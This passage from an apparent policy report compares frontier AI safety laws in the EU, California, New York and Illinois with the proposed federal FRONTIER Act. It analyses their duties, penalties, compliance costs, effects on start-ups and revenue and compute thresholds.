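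Article 55 of the Act requires the developer to test the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents without undue delay and keep the model secure. Article 53, which also covers less powerful models, requires technical documentation, information for firms that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

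The duty to reduce risks gives the Commission more discretion to judge a developer's work than American states have. A state can penalise developers for breaking their own frameworks, but the Commission can find their safeguards inadequate even if they used every one they had promised. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, a power that no state law gives officials.

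Under co-regulation, the law sets these broad duties and a code of practice turns them into specific steps. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission judged it adequate. Developers that sign the code can rely on it to show that they comply. Its safety chapter requires them to give the Commission's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each new model. They must report incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. They must also bring in outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified.

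A signatory mainly gains predictability. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the code, and it takes their commitments into account when it sets a fine. Signing does not give immunity, and a signatory that leaves the code must still meet every duty in the Act.

A developer that does not sign the code must show "alternative adequate means of compliance". The Commission has suggested that such developers compare their measures with those in the code and explain the gaps, and has warned that they may face more requests for information and access. In July 2025 Meta declined to sign, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. A newcomer without a large legal team would probably find it easier to follow the code than to defend an alternative, provided the code's steps suit a company of its size.

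OpenAI wanted American states to accept this route too. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reports that the company asked Governor Newsom in August 2025 to treat developers as compliant if they signed the EU code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. S.B. 53 as enacted allows a federal standard to substitute only for its incident reporting rules, and allows no other substitutes. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would have accepted a commitment to the EU's safety requirements from a developer with a similar safety protocol. S.B. 315 accepts only federal rules that include comparable audits.

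| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for the disclosure statement; 1 January 2028 for the framework and audit | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026; older models have until 2 August 2027 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency; incident reports also go to the Attorney General | AI Office |
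| Who seeks or imposes the main penalties | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General | European Commission |
| Deadline for most incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

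For a company with $2 billion in annual revenue, the maximum penalty for a first violation in any of the three states is $1 million, or 0.05% of revenue. Penalties for several violations could add up, but the EU's maximum is $60 million, or 3% of revenue. The state penalties alone are probably too small to deter a large developer, so deterrence depends largely on how much the developer fears the publicity or lawsuits that might follow.

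### The proposed FRONTIER Act

Congress is considering a bill that would go further than any state law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 in July 2026. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and divide developers into three tiers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office lists the duties of each tier.

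The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish a transparency report on each new model and to report critical safety incidents. The bill counts a loss of control or a theft of model weights as an incident even if nobody is hurt, so it would cover many cases that the state laws miss.

A "large" developer would also have to register, publish a framework and hire an outside auditor every year. A developer would count as large if it had at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years. The framework would have to meet minimum requirements set by the Under Secretary, whereas the state laws only list the topics a framework must cover. Developers would have a year after enactment to comply, or 90 days after first qualifying as large if that is later.

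The top tier covers developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire an independent verifier, an organisation licensed by the Under Secretary, to judge whether its framework and safeguards were good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, compares the ordinary audit to checking that a student's essay is complete and on topic, while the verifier has the harder job of judging the argument.

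To get a licence, a verifier would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan for how it would test developers. It would lose the licence if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This would give verifiers a strong reason to report problems.

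King, who supports the bill, expects competition between verifiers to improve their work, because no developer wants one that is slow, incompetent or expensive. But developers would choose their own verifiers, and some may prefer a lenient one. The threat of losing their licences discourages verifiers from being lenient only if the government investigates their work and is willing to revoke licences. The bill would also require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on whether verifiers remain independent.

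Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last up to 90 days, and renewing it would require new findings. Breaking an order could cost a developer $10 million per violation per day, and breaching the bill's ordinary duties could cost $1 million per violation per day. A developer that ignored its duties for a month could owe far more than under the state laws. The bill would also displace state frontier safety rules on transparency, audits and incident reports.

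The bill is still far from becoming law. The House referred it to two committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Eleven other AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated version, with the full text to follow, according to a press release published by Targeted News Service. The thresholds and penalties given here come from the July bill and may change in the update.

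### What legal force adds to a promise

The table compares the main voluntary promises with the duties now in law.

| Subject | Voluntary codes | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Seoul signatories promised to publish one | Large developers must publish one and follow it in all three states; signatories to the EU code give theirs to the AI Office |
| Changes to the framework | The developer can change it without explanation | The states require a published justification within 30 days of a material change |
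| New models | White House signatories promised in 2023 to report on capabilities | The states require a report by the day of release, with risk summaries from large developers |
| Risks from internal use | No regular reports to a government | The states require summaries, by default every three months |
| Incidents | A general promise to share information about risks | Fixed deadlines in the states and the EU code |
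| Outside checks | The Joint Commitment promises an independent check of controls | Illinois requires an annual audit; California and New York require disclosure of outsiders' involvement; the EU code requires outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| Honesty | Developers rely on their reputation and general consumer law | The states ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk |
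| Whistleblowers | No joint promise | California and Illinois ban retaliation and require an anonymous channel at large developers |
| Leaving | At any time | Only by leaving the law's scope, for example by keeping models out of the state |

The ban on false statements may matter most where nobody inspects a developer's work. A company that exaggerates its safeguards under a voluntary code risks embarrassment and perhaps a consumer protection case, while the state laws set a specific penalty for a large developer that misdescribes how it follows its framework. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt, so the ban mainly applies to deliberate or careless claims.

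Legislators can weaken a law, as developers can weaken a framework. New York cut the RAISE Act's maximum penalties by 90% before the act took effect. But it did so in a published bill that both chambers voted on, whereas Zhu found that developers left many changes to their frameworks out of their accounts of the revisions. A law also stays in force even if a developer's managers lose interest in safety or its competitors become less careful.

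### Which duties were new to established developers

An established developer that already has a framework and publishes a system card with each model has done much of the work that S.B. 53 requires, so the law did not create those costs. The California and New York legislatures both found that publishing frameworks was an industry best practice that the major developers had already adopted, but that not all developers gave consistent and sufficient information.

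For such a company, the new work is mostly meeting deadlines, sending regular summaries to officials, justifying changes and, where state law requires it, running a channel for whistleblowers. New York and Illinois also require companies to register and pay fees. Companies that follow the EU code already prepare frameworks and incident reports for the AI Office, so the state laws add even less work for them.

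The Illinois audit is probably the largest addition to developers' voluntary commitments. G42's voluntary framework was unusual in promising an annual audit, but the six signatories of the Joint Commitment have since promised an independent check of their controls. Keeping that promise would meet part of the audit requirement, and Illinois will require something similar from 2028 even if they break it.

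Stelling and colleagues assessed how well the voluntary frameworks managed risk, while the state laws mainly require frameworks to address certain topics. A framework could therefore score badly and still satisfy the law, so the low scores do not mean that developers had to do much more to comply.

A newcomer whose revenue passes the threshold could save some effort by copying the structure of its rivals' published frameworks, but it would still need to test its own models and keep its own promises.

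### Do transparency laws only write down existing practice?

Critics can cite this overlap to argue that transparency laws make developers file paperwork about things they already do. Transformer reports that opponents of S.B. 53 complained of needless paperwork, exposed trade secrets and a patchwork of state rules. The paperwork objection is partly right about the content of the state laws, which set no minimum level of safety and still let a developer weaken its framework if it publishes the change and explains why.

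Supporters answer that the purpose is to set a minimum standard. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, notes that S.B. 53 formalises what a few developers such as Anthropic already did, but also compels transparency from laboratories that had not followed best practice, such as xAI. Several signatories of the Seoul commitments did not publish the frameworks they had promised, which supports the argument that a law can change how other developers behave even if it only requires what the best ones already do.

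But the legal minimum may not apply to all of the companies that fell short, which include MiniMax and Z.ai. State law requires a company to publish a framework only if it has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and has over $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller developers behind the frontier can fall below either threshold, so the laws may change little at the companies with the weakest voluntary records, at least until those companies grow.

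Whether the objection succeeds depends on what one expects the laws to achieve. S.B. 53 and the RAISE Act probably won't make the leading developers much safer, because they mostly require developers to describe and follow their own rules. They are more useful for stopping a large developer from abandoning its framework or misrepresenting what it does. The EU's duty to reduce risks and the FRONTIER Act's verifiers answer the objection better, since under both an outsider could find that a developer's own rules are not good enough. They would also be more demanding for a new firm, which would have to satisfy that outsider as well as follow its own rules.

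## What compliance costs and who ends up paying

Frontier developers do not appear to have published how much they spend on complying with safety laws. The available estimates are forecasts that put compliance at a small share of the cost of building a frontier model. But a firm deciding whether to enter the market has to compare the compliance cost with its expected profit, which may be small. Developers may also pass some of the cost on to customers and partners, including firms that the rules do not cover.

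### What developers pay for

The table lists the main costs of a frontier safety regime. A cost counts as fixed if it would be about the same for a developer with a thousand customers as for one with a million, even if it recurs with every new model. The middle column is a judgement, since no public accounts separate these items.

| Cost | Fixed or growing with size | Where it arises |
|---|---|---|
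| Testing models for dangerous capabilities | Mostly fixed for each model | Voluntary codes and law |
| Protecting model weights | Large fixed part; grows with staff and data centres | Voluntary codes and law |
| Frameworks, model reports and other documents | Mostly fixed | Voluntary codes and law |
| Safety and compliance staff | Fixed minimum, then grows slowly | Voluntary codes and law |
| Outside audits | Fixed minimum; grows with the complexity of the firm | The Joint Commitment; Illinois law from 2028 |
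| Legal advice | Mostly fixed for each jurisdiction | Mainly law |
| Registration fees | Depends on how the state divides its costs | Law |
| Delay to a release | Grows with the profit the model would have earned | Voluntary codes and law |
| Expected penalties | Capped at a fixed sum in US states; grows with turnover for large firms in the EU | Law |

The cost of a safety standard is only the extra spending it causes, because a developer would pay for some of the required measures anyway. For example, a developer's model weights are among its most valuable property, so it has good commercial reasons to guard them even without a standard.

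Testing is expensive partly because someone has to invent the tests. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that developers do too little safety research because it has high upfront costs and much of the benefit goes to other firms. If the leading developers publish their tests and methods, a newcomer can use them without repeating the research, so its fixed cost may be lower than theirs was.

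### When compliance keeps a firm out

A firm has reason to enter the market if

V > K + F + cT + pL

where V is its expected profit before the costs on the right, discounted to today's value. K is the cost of building the model and F is the fixed compliance cost. A month's delay costs c, and the standard delays the release by T months. The firm expects to pay a penalty of size L with probability p.

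Suppose two firms each face a fixed compliance cost of $10 million a year for three years, or $30 million in total. The figures below are illustrative and in millions of dollars.

| | Large entrant | Small entrant |
|---|---|---|
| Expected profit before these costs (V) | 5,600 | 175 |
| Building the model (K) | 5,000 | 150 |
| Fixed compliance cost (F) | 30 | 30 |
| One month's delay (cT) | 50 | 2 |
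| 10% chance of a $1 million penalty (pL) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| What remains | 519.9 | −7.1 |
| What would remain if F were zero | 549.9 | 22.9 |
| Decision | Enters | Stays out because of F |

The fixed compliance cost, F, equals 0.6% of the large entrant's building cost and 20% of the small entrant's. It keeps the small firm out because that firm's profit after all other costs would be only $22.9 million. In general, F keeps a firm out when its profit after all other costs is positive but smaller than F.

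F can keep a large firm out too. If the large entrant expected a profit of $5,070 million before costs, it would have $19.9 million left before paying F, so it would lose money by entering. But the firm could hardly forecast the profit on a $5 billion project to within $30 million, so an expense of that size would rarely determine whether it entered.

Suppose a start-up expects to earn only $4 billion from the $5 billion model because few customers know its name. The cost of building the model (K) is far larger than the cost of compliance (F), and the start-up would stay out of the market even if every safety duty were removed.

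*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) makes a similar argument about rules that apply only above a compute threshold. A developer that can afford so much computation can probably also afford the scrutiny, so compliance would be a small fraction of its costs. Belfield reasons from the size of training budgets and does not measure compliance costs. The argument is persuasive for firms entering at the frontier, but much less so for developers of less expensive models that might pass a fixed threshold as computing gets cheaper.

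The example probably overstates the danger that American state laws pose to small entrants, because firms with revenue of $500 million or less are exempt from most of the duties. It is more accurate where a rule has no such exemption, or where large customers require the same safeguards from every supplier. In those cases it may also understate the burden, because a start-up often has to pay for compliance before it has any sales, with money from investors who want a high return.

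### The cost of delay and penalties

No state law makes a developer wait for approval, so the only delay under these laws is the extra time needed to finish the tests and reports. The voluntary federal review could add up to 30 days before a developer gives trusted partners access. MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing over twelve months, so a company of its size would spend nearly $12 million on computing during a month's wait. A delay can also reduce a leader's advantage if its rivals are only a few months behind.

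*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) disputes the assumption that safety rules slow developers down, arguing that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can streamline development. Much of the research on this question concerns environmental regulation, where firms had longer to adapt. Good rules may save time overall, but a rule requiring a test before release still delays any developer that would have skipped the test.

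Expected penalties are a minor cost under the state laws, as in the example above, but California's vetoed S.B. 1047 would have made them much larger. For some harms, the bill would have allowed penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for repeat offences. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's final training run cost $490 million, which would have put the maximums at about $49 million and $147 million. Because the penalties would have risen with the cost of training, they would have fallen less heavily on developers of cheap models than a flat fine does.

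*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), compared American security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It found that regulators used penalties sparingly and typically gave firms a chance to correct their failings first. If AI regulators do the same, the chance of a penalty will be low for any firm that cooperates.

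A large penalty may also deter a poor firm less, since the firm cannot pay more than it owns. Trout lists this problem, which lawyers call being "judgment-proof", among the reasons that liability can fail to make firms careful. A start-up with $20 million in assets would lose at most $20 million, whether a court ordered it to pay $49 million or $147 million. Large penalties therefore deter established companies more than start-ups, and are less of an obstacle to entry than their size suggests. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, argues for compulsory insurance, which would remove some of the start-ups' advantage.

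### What official analyses of the state laws counted

California's legislature had official estimates of what S.B. 53 would cost the state, but not what it would cost developers. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) reported that the state's Department of Justice expected to spend about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that on eight staff and outside consultants. Another agency expected to spend $2.5 million planning a public computing cluster. The committee listed no costs for developers' staff, tests or audits.

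Those figures describe the bill as it stood in July 2025. That version would have required an annual outside audit starting in 2030, but the legislature removed this requirement before passing the bill. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), later amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, simplified the disclosures and narrowed several types of reportable incident. Each change probably lowered developers' costs, though the committee did not say by how much.

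The Secure AI Project and its allies argued that the bill would put no burden on smaller companies and that its demands on large ones were "minimal" compared with what they already did voluntarily (reproduced in California Senate Rules Committee, 2025). This is advocacy, since the Secure AI Project co-sponsored the bill. The claim is plausible for companies that already had frameworks and system cards, but the supporters gave no figures.

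There seems to be no official estimate of what New York's RAISE Act costs developers. New York charges large developers for the cost of running its scheme, so they bear the government's costs as well as their own. If New York's office spent $2 million a year, as California's Department of Justice expected to, and divided the bill equally among five companies, each would pay $400,000 a year. A more ambitious regulator would cost more. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) estimated that a proposed ballot measure to create a commission for frontier AI companies would cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year, mostly covered by fees, assessments and penalties. It called the effect on companies' investment uncertain and did not estimate it.

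Federal agencies often have to estimate what it will cost to comply with their rules. Mitch and colleagues report that the Department of Homeland Security estimated facilities' compliance costs when it introduced security rules for chemical plants, and that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does similar analyses for any action expected to affect its licensees' resources. Such an analysis for frontier AI would be useful because it would require identifying which costs the law adds to existing practice.

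### An estimate for general-purpose models

The most relevant published figure comes from *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) by The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit. It estimated that complying with the European Parliament's draft rules for general-purpose models would cost between 0.07% and 1.34% of the capital spending needed to build a model.

The Future Society calculated the estimate by adding the costs of internal and external evaluations, technical documentation and a quality management system, which is a set of procedures for checking a firm's own work. It assumed San Francisco salaries, five people working full-time for three months on each model, and a second external evaluation after the model failed the first. It described these assumptions as conservative, meaning that they should overstate the cost rather than understate it.

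If the same percentages applied to a $490 million training run, compliance would cost between about $0.3 million and $6.6 million. The percentages are presumably highest for the cheapest models, because much of the work is the same for every model. This would match the example above, in which an expense that was trivial for one entrant was decisive for the other.

The true cost could be higher than the estimate, which dates from December 2023 and covers a draft of the Act. The final Act and its code of practice have more detailed safety steps. Five people for three months also seems low for a developer that now has to file incident reports, update its framework and test each major release. The estimate also omits delay and the protection of model weights, which could be among the largest costs. At five times the upper estimate, compliance would still cost less than 7% of what it costs to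 build the model, but that could eliminate the profit of a firm with thin margins.

### The dispute over the 17% figure

The most quoted estimate of AI compliance costs, 17%, has little to do with frontier models. It comes from the *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), written for the European Commission. The study took a typical AI system that cost €170,000 to develop and estimated that meeting the proposed requirements for high-risk systems, which are those used in sensitive areas such as screening job applicants, would cost about €29,000, or 17% of the development cost.

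The figure was soon quoted without its qualifications. In a headline, the legal information service DataGuidance put the cost of compliance at 17% of total AI investment, without saying that the figure concerned high-risk systems. The Center for Data Innovation, part of a pro-industry American think tank, said in a study that the Act would reduce AI investment by almost 20%, and that a small or medium-sized firm deploying a high-risk system could pay up to €400,000. Mueller announced the study in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*.

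CEPS (2021), a Brussels think tank that had helped produce the original study, replied that the 17% applied only to high-risk systems, and only to firms that did not yet meet any of the requirements. A firm that already tested and documented its systems would pay less. If a tenth of AI spending went on high-risk systems and compliance added 17% to their cost, total spending would rise by only 1.7%.

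The €400,000 figure depends on the cost of a quality management system. CEPS had estimated that setting one up from scratch would cost between €193,000 and €330,000, and maintaining it another €71,400 a year. The top of that range plus one year's maintenance is €401,400, which is probably where the Center for Data Innovation got its figure. CEPS objected that a firm pays the full amount only if it has no such system already, and that each further product costs less once the system is in place.

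The main disagreement was whether to count the cost of a quality management system. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Mueller defended including it, while Commission staff said that doing so would be "misleading" because most companies making AI systems already had such systems. Tech Monitor also reported that an EU official rejected the €400,000 figure. The Commission's argument is reasonable for medical device makers, which existing law already regulates closely, but weaker for software start-ups, the firms that matter most for market entry.

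Critics also argued that the official estimates were too low. Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, objected that they assumed a wage of €32 an hour, when AI developers and compliance specialists earn far more. Higher wages would raise the compliance cost in euros, but they would raise the percentage by less, because the €170,000 cost of developing an AI system is also largely wages and would rise too.

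The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* still uses the larger figure of €31 billion, and also cites a 2025 estimate by the German AI Association of €300,000 a year, including over €200,000 for certification. The auditor BSI (2025) charges €2,390 a day to assess a quality management system under the AI Act, so €200,000 would buy about 84 days of assessment. A small firm with one product would presumably need far fewer, so the association's figure must include other work or assume a complicated case.

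None of these figures is suitable for estimating a frontier developer's compliance costs, because the duties and the cost of the product are different. At 17%, compliance for a $490 million training run would cost $83 million, more than twelve times The Future Society's upper estimate. For a start-up that builds a hiring tool on another firm's model, however, the high-risk rules may cost much more than anything in the frontier safety laws.

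### How small firms coped with security rules

Case studies by Mitch and colleagues show why the same rule can be harder for a small firm to follow, though they give no cost figures for such firms. They report that many small businesses, particularly start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, described the rules for handling classified information and defence data as significant barriers to winning federal contracts. These firms often had no security team, and had to keep paying for upgrades, assessments and training after the initial work. Some gave up defence work or never tried to get it.

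The case studies also suggest that flexible rules, which set a goal and let each firm decide how to reach it, don't always save money. A firm with experts can find the cheapest method, but a firm without them still has to assess its own risks and defend its plan. Small health care providers struggled with the risk assessments that American privacy law required, while one security manager found the detailed rules for classified information easier to follow because they left little to interpret.

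S.B. 53 is flexible in that each large developer writes its own framework. An experienced developer can describe what it already does, but a fast-growing newcomer that has never written a safety framework might prefer a standard checklist, even a long one. Where the federal government could not relax requirements for small contractors, it gave them free advice and training, and an AI regulator could do the same.

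These comparisons are limited because the small contractors reported their own difficulties and had an interest in lighter rules. They were also much smaller than any company that state law treats as a large frontier developer. Their experience is a better guide to what would happen if contracts imposed similar duties on start-ups.

### Compliance costs and firm size

Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, found that firms with around 500 employees spent the largest share of their wages on compliance. Their share was about 47% higher than that of the smallest firms and 18% higher than that of the largest, which implies that the largest firms' share was about a quarter higher than the smallest firms'. If compliance costs were entirely fixed, the smallest firms would spend the largest share of their budgets on them.

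Trebbi and colleagues estimated compliance costs from the work employees do rather than by asking firms. They rated how closely each of 19,636 job tasks related to regulation, and used this to estimate the share of each occupation's work that was compliance. They combined these estimates with government data on jobs and wages at about 1.2 million workplaces between 2002 and 2014. The average firm spent 1.34% of its wage bill on compliance under their narrowest definition and 3.33% under a broad one that included tax. Adding the cost of equipment raised the total by about a fifth but did not change the pattern.

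Trebbi and colleagues found evidence for two causes. Many rules exempt small firms or require less of them, so firms take on new duties as they grow. Large firms can save money by giving the work to specialists and spreading the cost over a bigger business. The researchers found no evidence that inspectors' treatment of small and large firms explained much of the difference. The journal version by Trebbi and Zhang reports the same percentages.

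Compliance may therefore be hardest for an AI developer after it enters the market, when it has outgrown an exemption but is still too small to spread the cost widely. Headcount is a poor guide to when this will happen, because frontier laws set their thresholds by revenue and computation, and an AI company can have few staff and a very large computing budget.

The study also provides little evidence about firms that never entered the market. It covers existing firms and does not separately measure the one-time cost of learning the rules and setting up a compliance system, which newcomers face. It excludes work by outside lawyers and auditors as well. In industry surveys, that work accounts for only 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing, but it could be a larger share for a start-up with no compliance staff.

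### How costs reach firms outside the rules

A firm that only builds on another company's model has no duties under New York's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) confirms. It may still bear part of the cost if a regulated firm shifts its compliance costs onto customers, suppliers or partners, which is called pass-through.

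Official estimates have mostly ignored who ends up paying. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* notes that the study behind the 17% figure calculated only total compliance costs, not how much firms would pass on to consumers or whether small firms would bear a disproportionate share.

A fixed cost gives a developer little reason to raise its prices. If it already charges the most profitable price, a new fixed cost lowers its profit but does not change which price is best. Costs that grow with use, such as checking every answer for dangerous content, give it more reason to raise prices because they make each extra sale more expensive. A fixed cost could still raise prices if it drove out a competitor. The amounts are probably small in either case. For a developer that earns $2 billion a year, $10 million is 0.5% of revenue.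 No study has yet measured the effect of frontier safety laws on model prices.

A developer that must report an incident in New York within 72 hours may depend on a business customer to tell it what happened. It therefore has a reason to write contracts that make customers keep records and report problems quickly. A start-up that signs such a contract might then need monitoring systems that no law requires it to have. This is plausible, but there is little public evidence that developers have changed their contracts because of the new laws.

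A developer can avoid a rule by not releasing its model where the rule applies, which leaves local start-ups with fewer models to build on. Meta said in July 2024 that it would withhold its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because of the unpredictable regulatory environment. This shows that companies do withhold models in response to regulation, but it is weak evidence about safety laws because Meta's dispute with European regulators at the time was mainly about using personal data for training.

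Large customers can require suppliers to meet standards that the law does not impose on them. The evidence from other industries is strongest for this practice. The small contractors in Mitch and colleagues' study could legally have ignored the defence rules, but only by giving up the contracts. Payment card companies likewise agreed on a common security standard and applied it to merchants and payment processors. Banks or hospitals could similarly make a voluntary code a condition of buying from AI suppliers, but it is unclear how many have done so for frontier safety.

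Illinois will require audits from 2028, and few firms are likely to qualify to carry them out at first. If the largest developers book most of the auditors' time, a smaller company that wants an audit to reassure its customers could face higher prices or a long wait. Mitch and colleagues report that the federal scheme for approving cloud services similarly struggled to keep up with the number of providers seeking approval, and that some agencies used uncertified services in the meantime. The EU's code already excuses developers that cannot find a qualified outside evaluator.

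### Firms that modify a model

In the EU, a firm that modifies another company's model can itself become legally responsible as a provider of a general-purpose model. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10^24 operations, the firm would become a provider once its own training passed 10^24.

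Developers often keep secret how much computation they used to train a model. If a firm modifying the model cannot find out or estimate that amount, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. Most start-ups that adapt a model to a particular task use far less computation than this, and the Commission expected few modifications to exceed the threshold at first.

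When a firm modifies a model enough to cross the threshold, its duties depend on the original model. If that model does not pose systemic risk, the firm has to document only its own changes and the new training data, and does not have to reconstruct the model's whole history. If the model does pose systemic risk, the firm takes on the safety duties for models of that kind, including risk assessment and incident reporting. Those duties could be a serious expense for a company that had planned to save money by building on someone else's model.

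American state law places a lighter burden on firms that modify existing models. California's definition of a frontier developer covers only a firm that has itself used, or intends to use, enough computation to pass the 10^26 threshold. A start-up that adapts a frontier model using a small fraction of that computation has no obligations under S.B. 53, even if the result is as capable as the original.

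## Size thresholds and exemptions for smaller developers

The cost of a safety law to a small developer depends mostly on whether the law applies to it in full. Most of the duties in California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. Earlier versions of both would have applied in full to any developer whose models took enough computation or money to train, regardless of the developer's revenue. The revenue exemption protects young firms from fixed compliance costs, but it may also cover firms whose models are as dangerous as those of the largest companies.

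### Ways to measure size

Legislators want to regulate dangerous models, but danger is hard to measure, so they use proxies. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) compared these proxies in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Newsom requested. They asked how early a developer could know whether the rules applied to it, how easily each proxy could be measured, and whether outsiders could check the measurement.

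| Measure | Where it appears | When a developer knows its status | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | All the American laws and bills here; the EU's AI Act | Before training | Efficient models, and abilities that come from extra computation after training |
| Training cost | S.B. 1047; the first RAISE Act | Before training, from an estimate | Dangerous models that are cheap to train |
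| Revenue | S.B. 53; the amended RAISE Act; Illinois's S.B. 315; the FRONTIER Act | When the accounting period ends | Well-funded developers with few sales |
| Development spending | The FRONTIER Act | From its own accounts | Firms that learn cheaply from the leaders |
| Capability | One factor in EU designation | After training and testing | Dangers that the tests fail to reveal |
| Number of users | One factor in EU designation | After release | Harm from a model with few users |
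| Direct designation | The EU's AI Act | When the regulator decides | Models that the regulator has overlooked |

A firm planning to enter the market needs to know early whether it will be exempt, because it has to tell investors what its costs will be. A compute threshold makes this possible, since developers plan their compute before training. A capability test measures danger more directly, but a developer would have to build the model and pay for the tests before learning whether it was exempt.

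Bommasani and colleagues advised against using compute alone, suggesting it instead as an easy first filter to find developers that deserve a closer look. They were more sceptical of general measures of company size. Small developers such as China's DeepSeek can build influential and potentially risky models, while a company-wide measure can include a huge firm in another industry that is only experimenting with AI. But they accepted that an exemption based on revenue or headcount may be appropriate if the aim is to encourage start-ups.

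### How the American thresholds changed

The table follows the limits through successive texts. Every text uses 10^26 operations, but the additional tests differ.

| Text | Additional test for the model | Test for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| S.B. 1047, vetoed in September 2024 | Training cost over $100 million | None |
| S.B. 53, early July 2025 | None | None |
| S.B. 53, mid-July 2025 amendments | None | Over $100 million in annual revenue |
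| S.B. 53 as enacted | None | Over $500 million in annual revenue for most duties |
| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | Training cost over $100 million | Over $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models |
| RAISE Act as amended in 2026 | None | Over $500 million in annual revenue for most duties |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026, "large" tier | None | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
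| FRONTIER Act, July 2026, "very large" tier | None | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |

AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) describes California's first attempt, under which developers would have estimated training cost from average cloud prices at the start of training. The bill also covered fine-tuned versions of covered models if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost over $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute thresholds, but the dollar amounts would have risen only with inflation.

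A cost test and a compute test can cover the same models at first but different ones as the price of computation changes. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Training a model with 10^26 operations would then take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million, so the model would meet both of S.B. 1047's tests. If the price of computation halved, the same training would cost $70 million, and S.B. 1047 would no longer cover the model, though S.B. 53 would still count it as a frontier model. Cheaper computing therefore exempts newcomers from a cost test but brings more of them under a compute test, because more of them can afford to train models that large.

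S.B. 53 had no revenue limit until July 2025, when the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added one of $100 million "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups" (*SB 53*, 2025). By September the limit was $500 million, one of several changes that the committee attributed to opponents' concerns. Legislators also removed the Attorney General's power to redefine which developers the bill covered. The bill's stated purpose was to carry out the recommendations of Bommasani and colleagues, but it ended up with both a compute threshold and a company-wide revenue test of the kind they had cautioned against.

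New York replaced a spending test with a revenue test. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a developer as "large" if it had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing to train such models. A start-up that spent $150 million of investors' money on one model would have had to comply in full before it sold anything. Under the amended law, the same start-up avoids most duties until its revenue passes $500 million. The National Law Review links that figure to negotiations by Governor Hochul. Its summary also lists the old $100 million spending test as part of the amended law, but the final text from the New York State Legislature omits it.

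The FRONTIER Act bases its size tiers on both revenue and spending. The July text from the U.S. House measures both over the preceding 36 months, so the top tier's $5 billion revenue threshold averages about $1.7 billion a year, and the "large" tier's $50 million averages under $17 million. Unlike state law, the bill would classify a developer with $400 million in annual revenue and $1 billion in recent AI spending as "large", but it would not give that label to a retailer with $10 billion in annual revenue that spent $300 million on a single frontier model, which state law would.

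The spending test would probably keep some followers out of the "large" tier. Denain and Wu estimate that MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing over twelve months, which would come to $423 million over three years. The bill also counts other development costs, but these could more than double the total and still leave MiniMax below $1 billion. Because the bill counts spending on security and evaluation too, a developer just below the limit could move into the "large" tier by testing its models more thoroughly.

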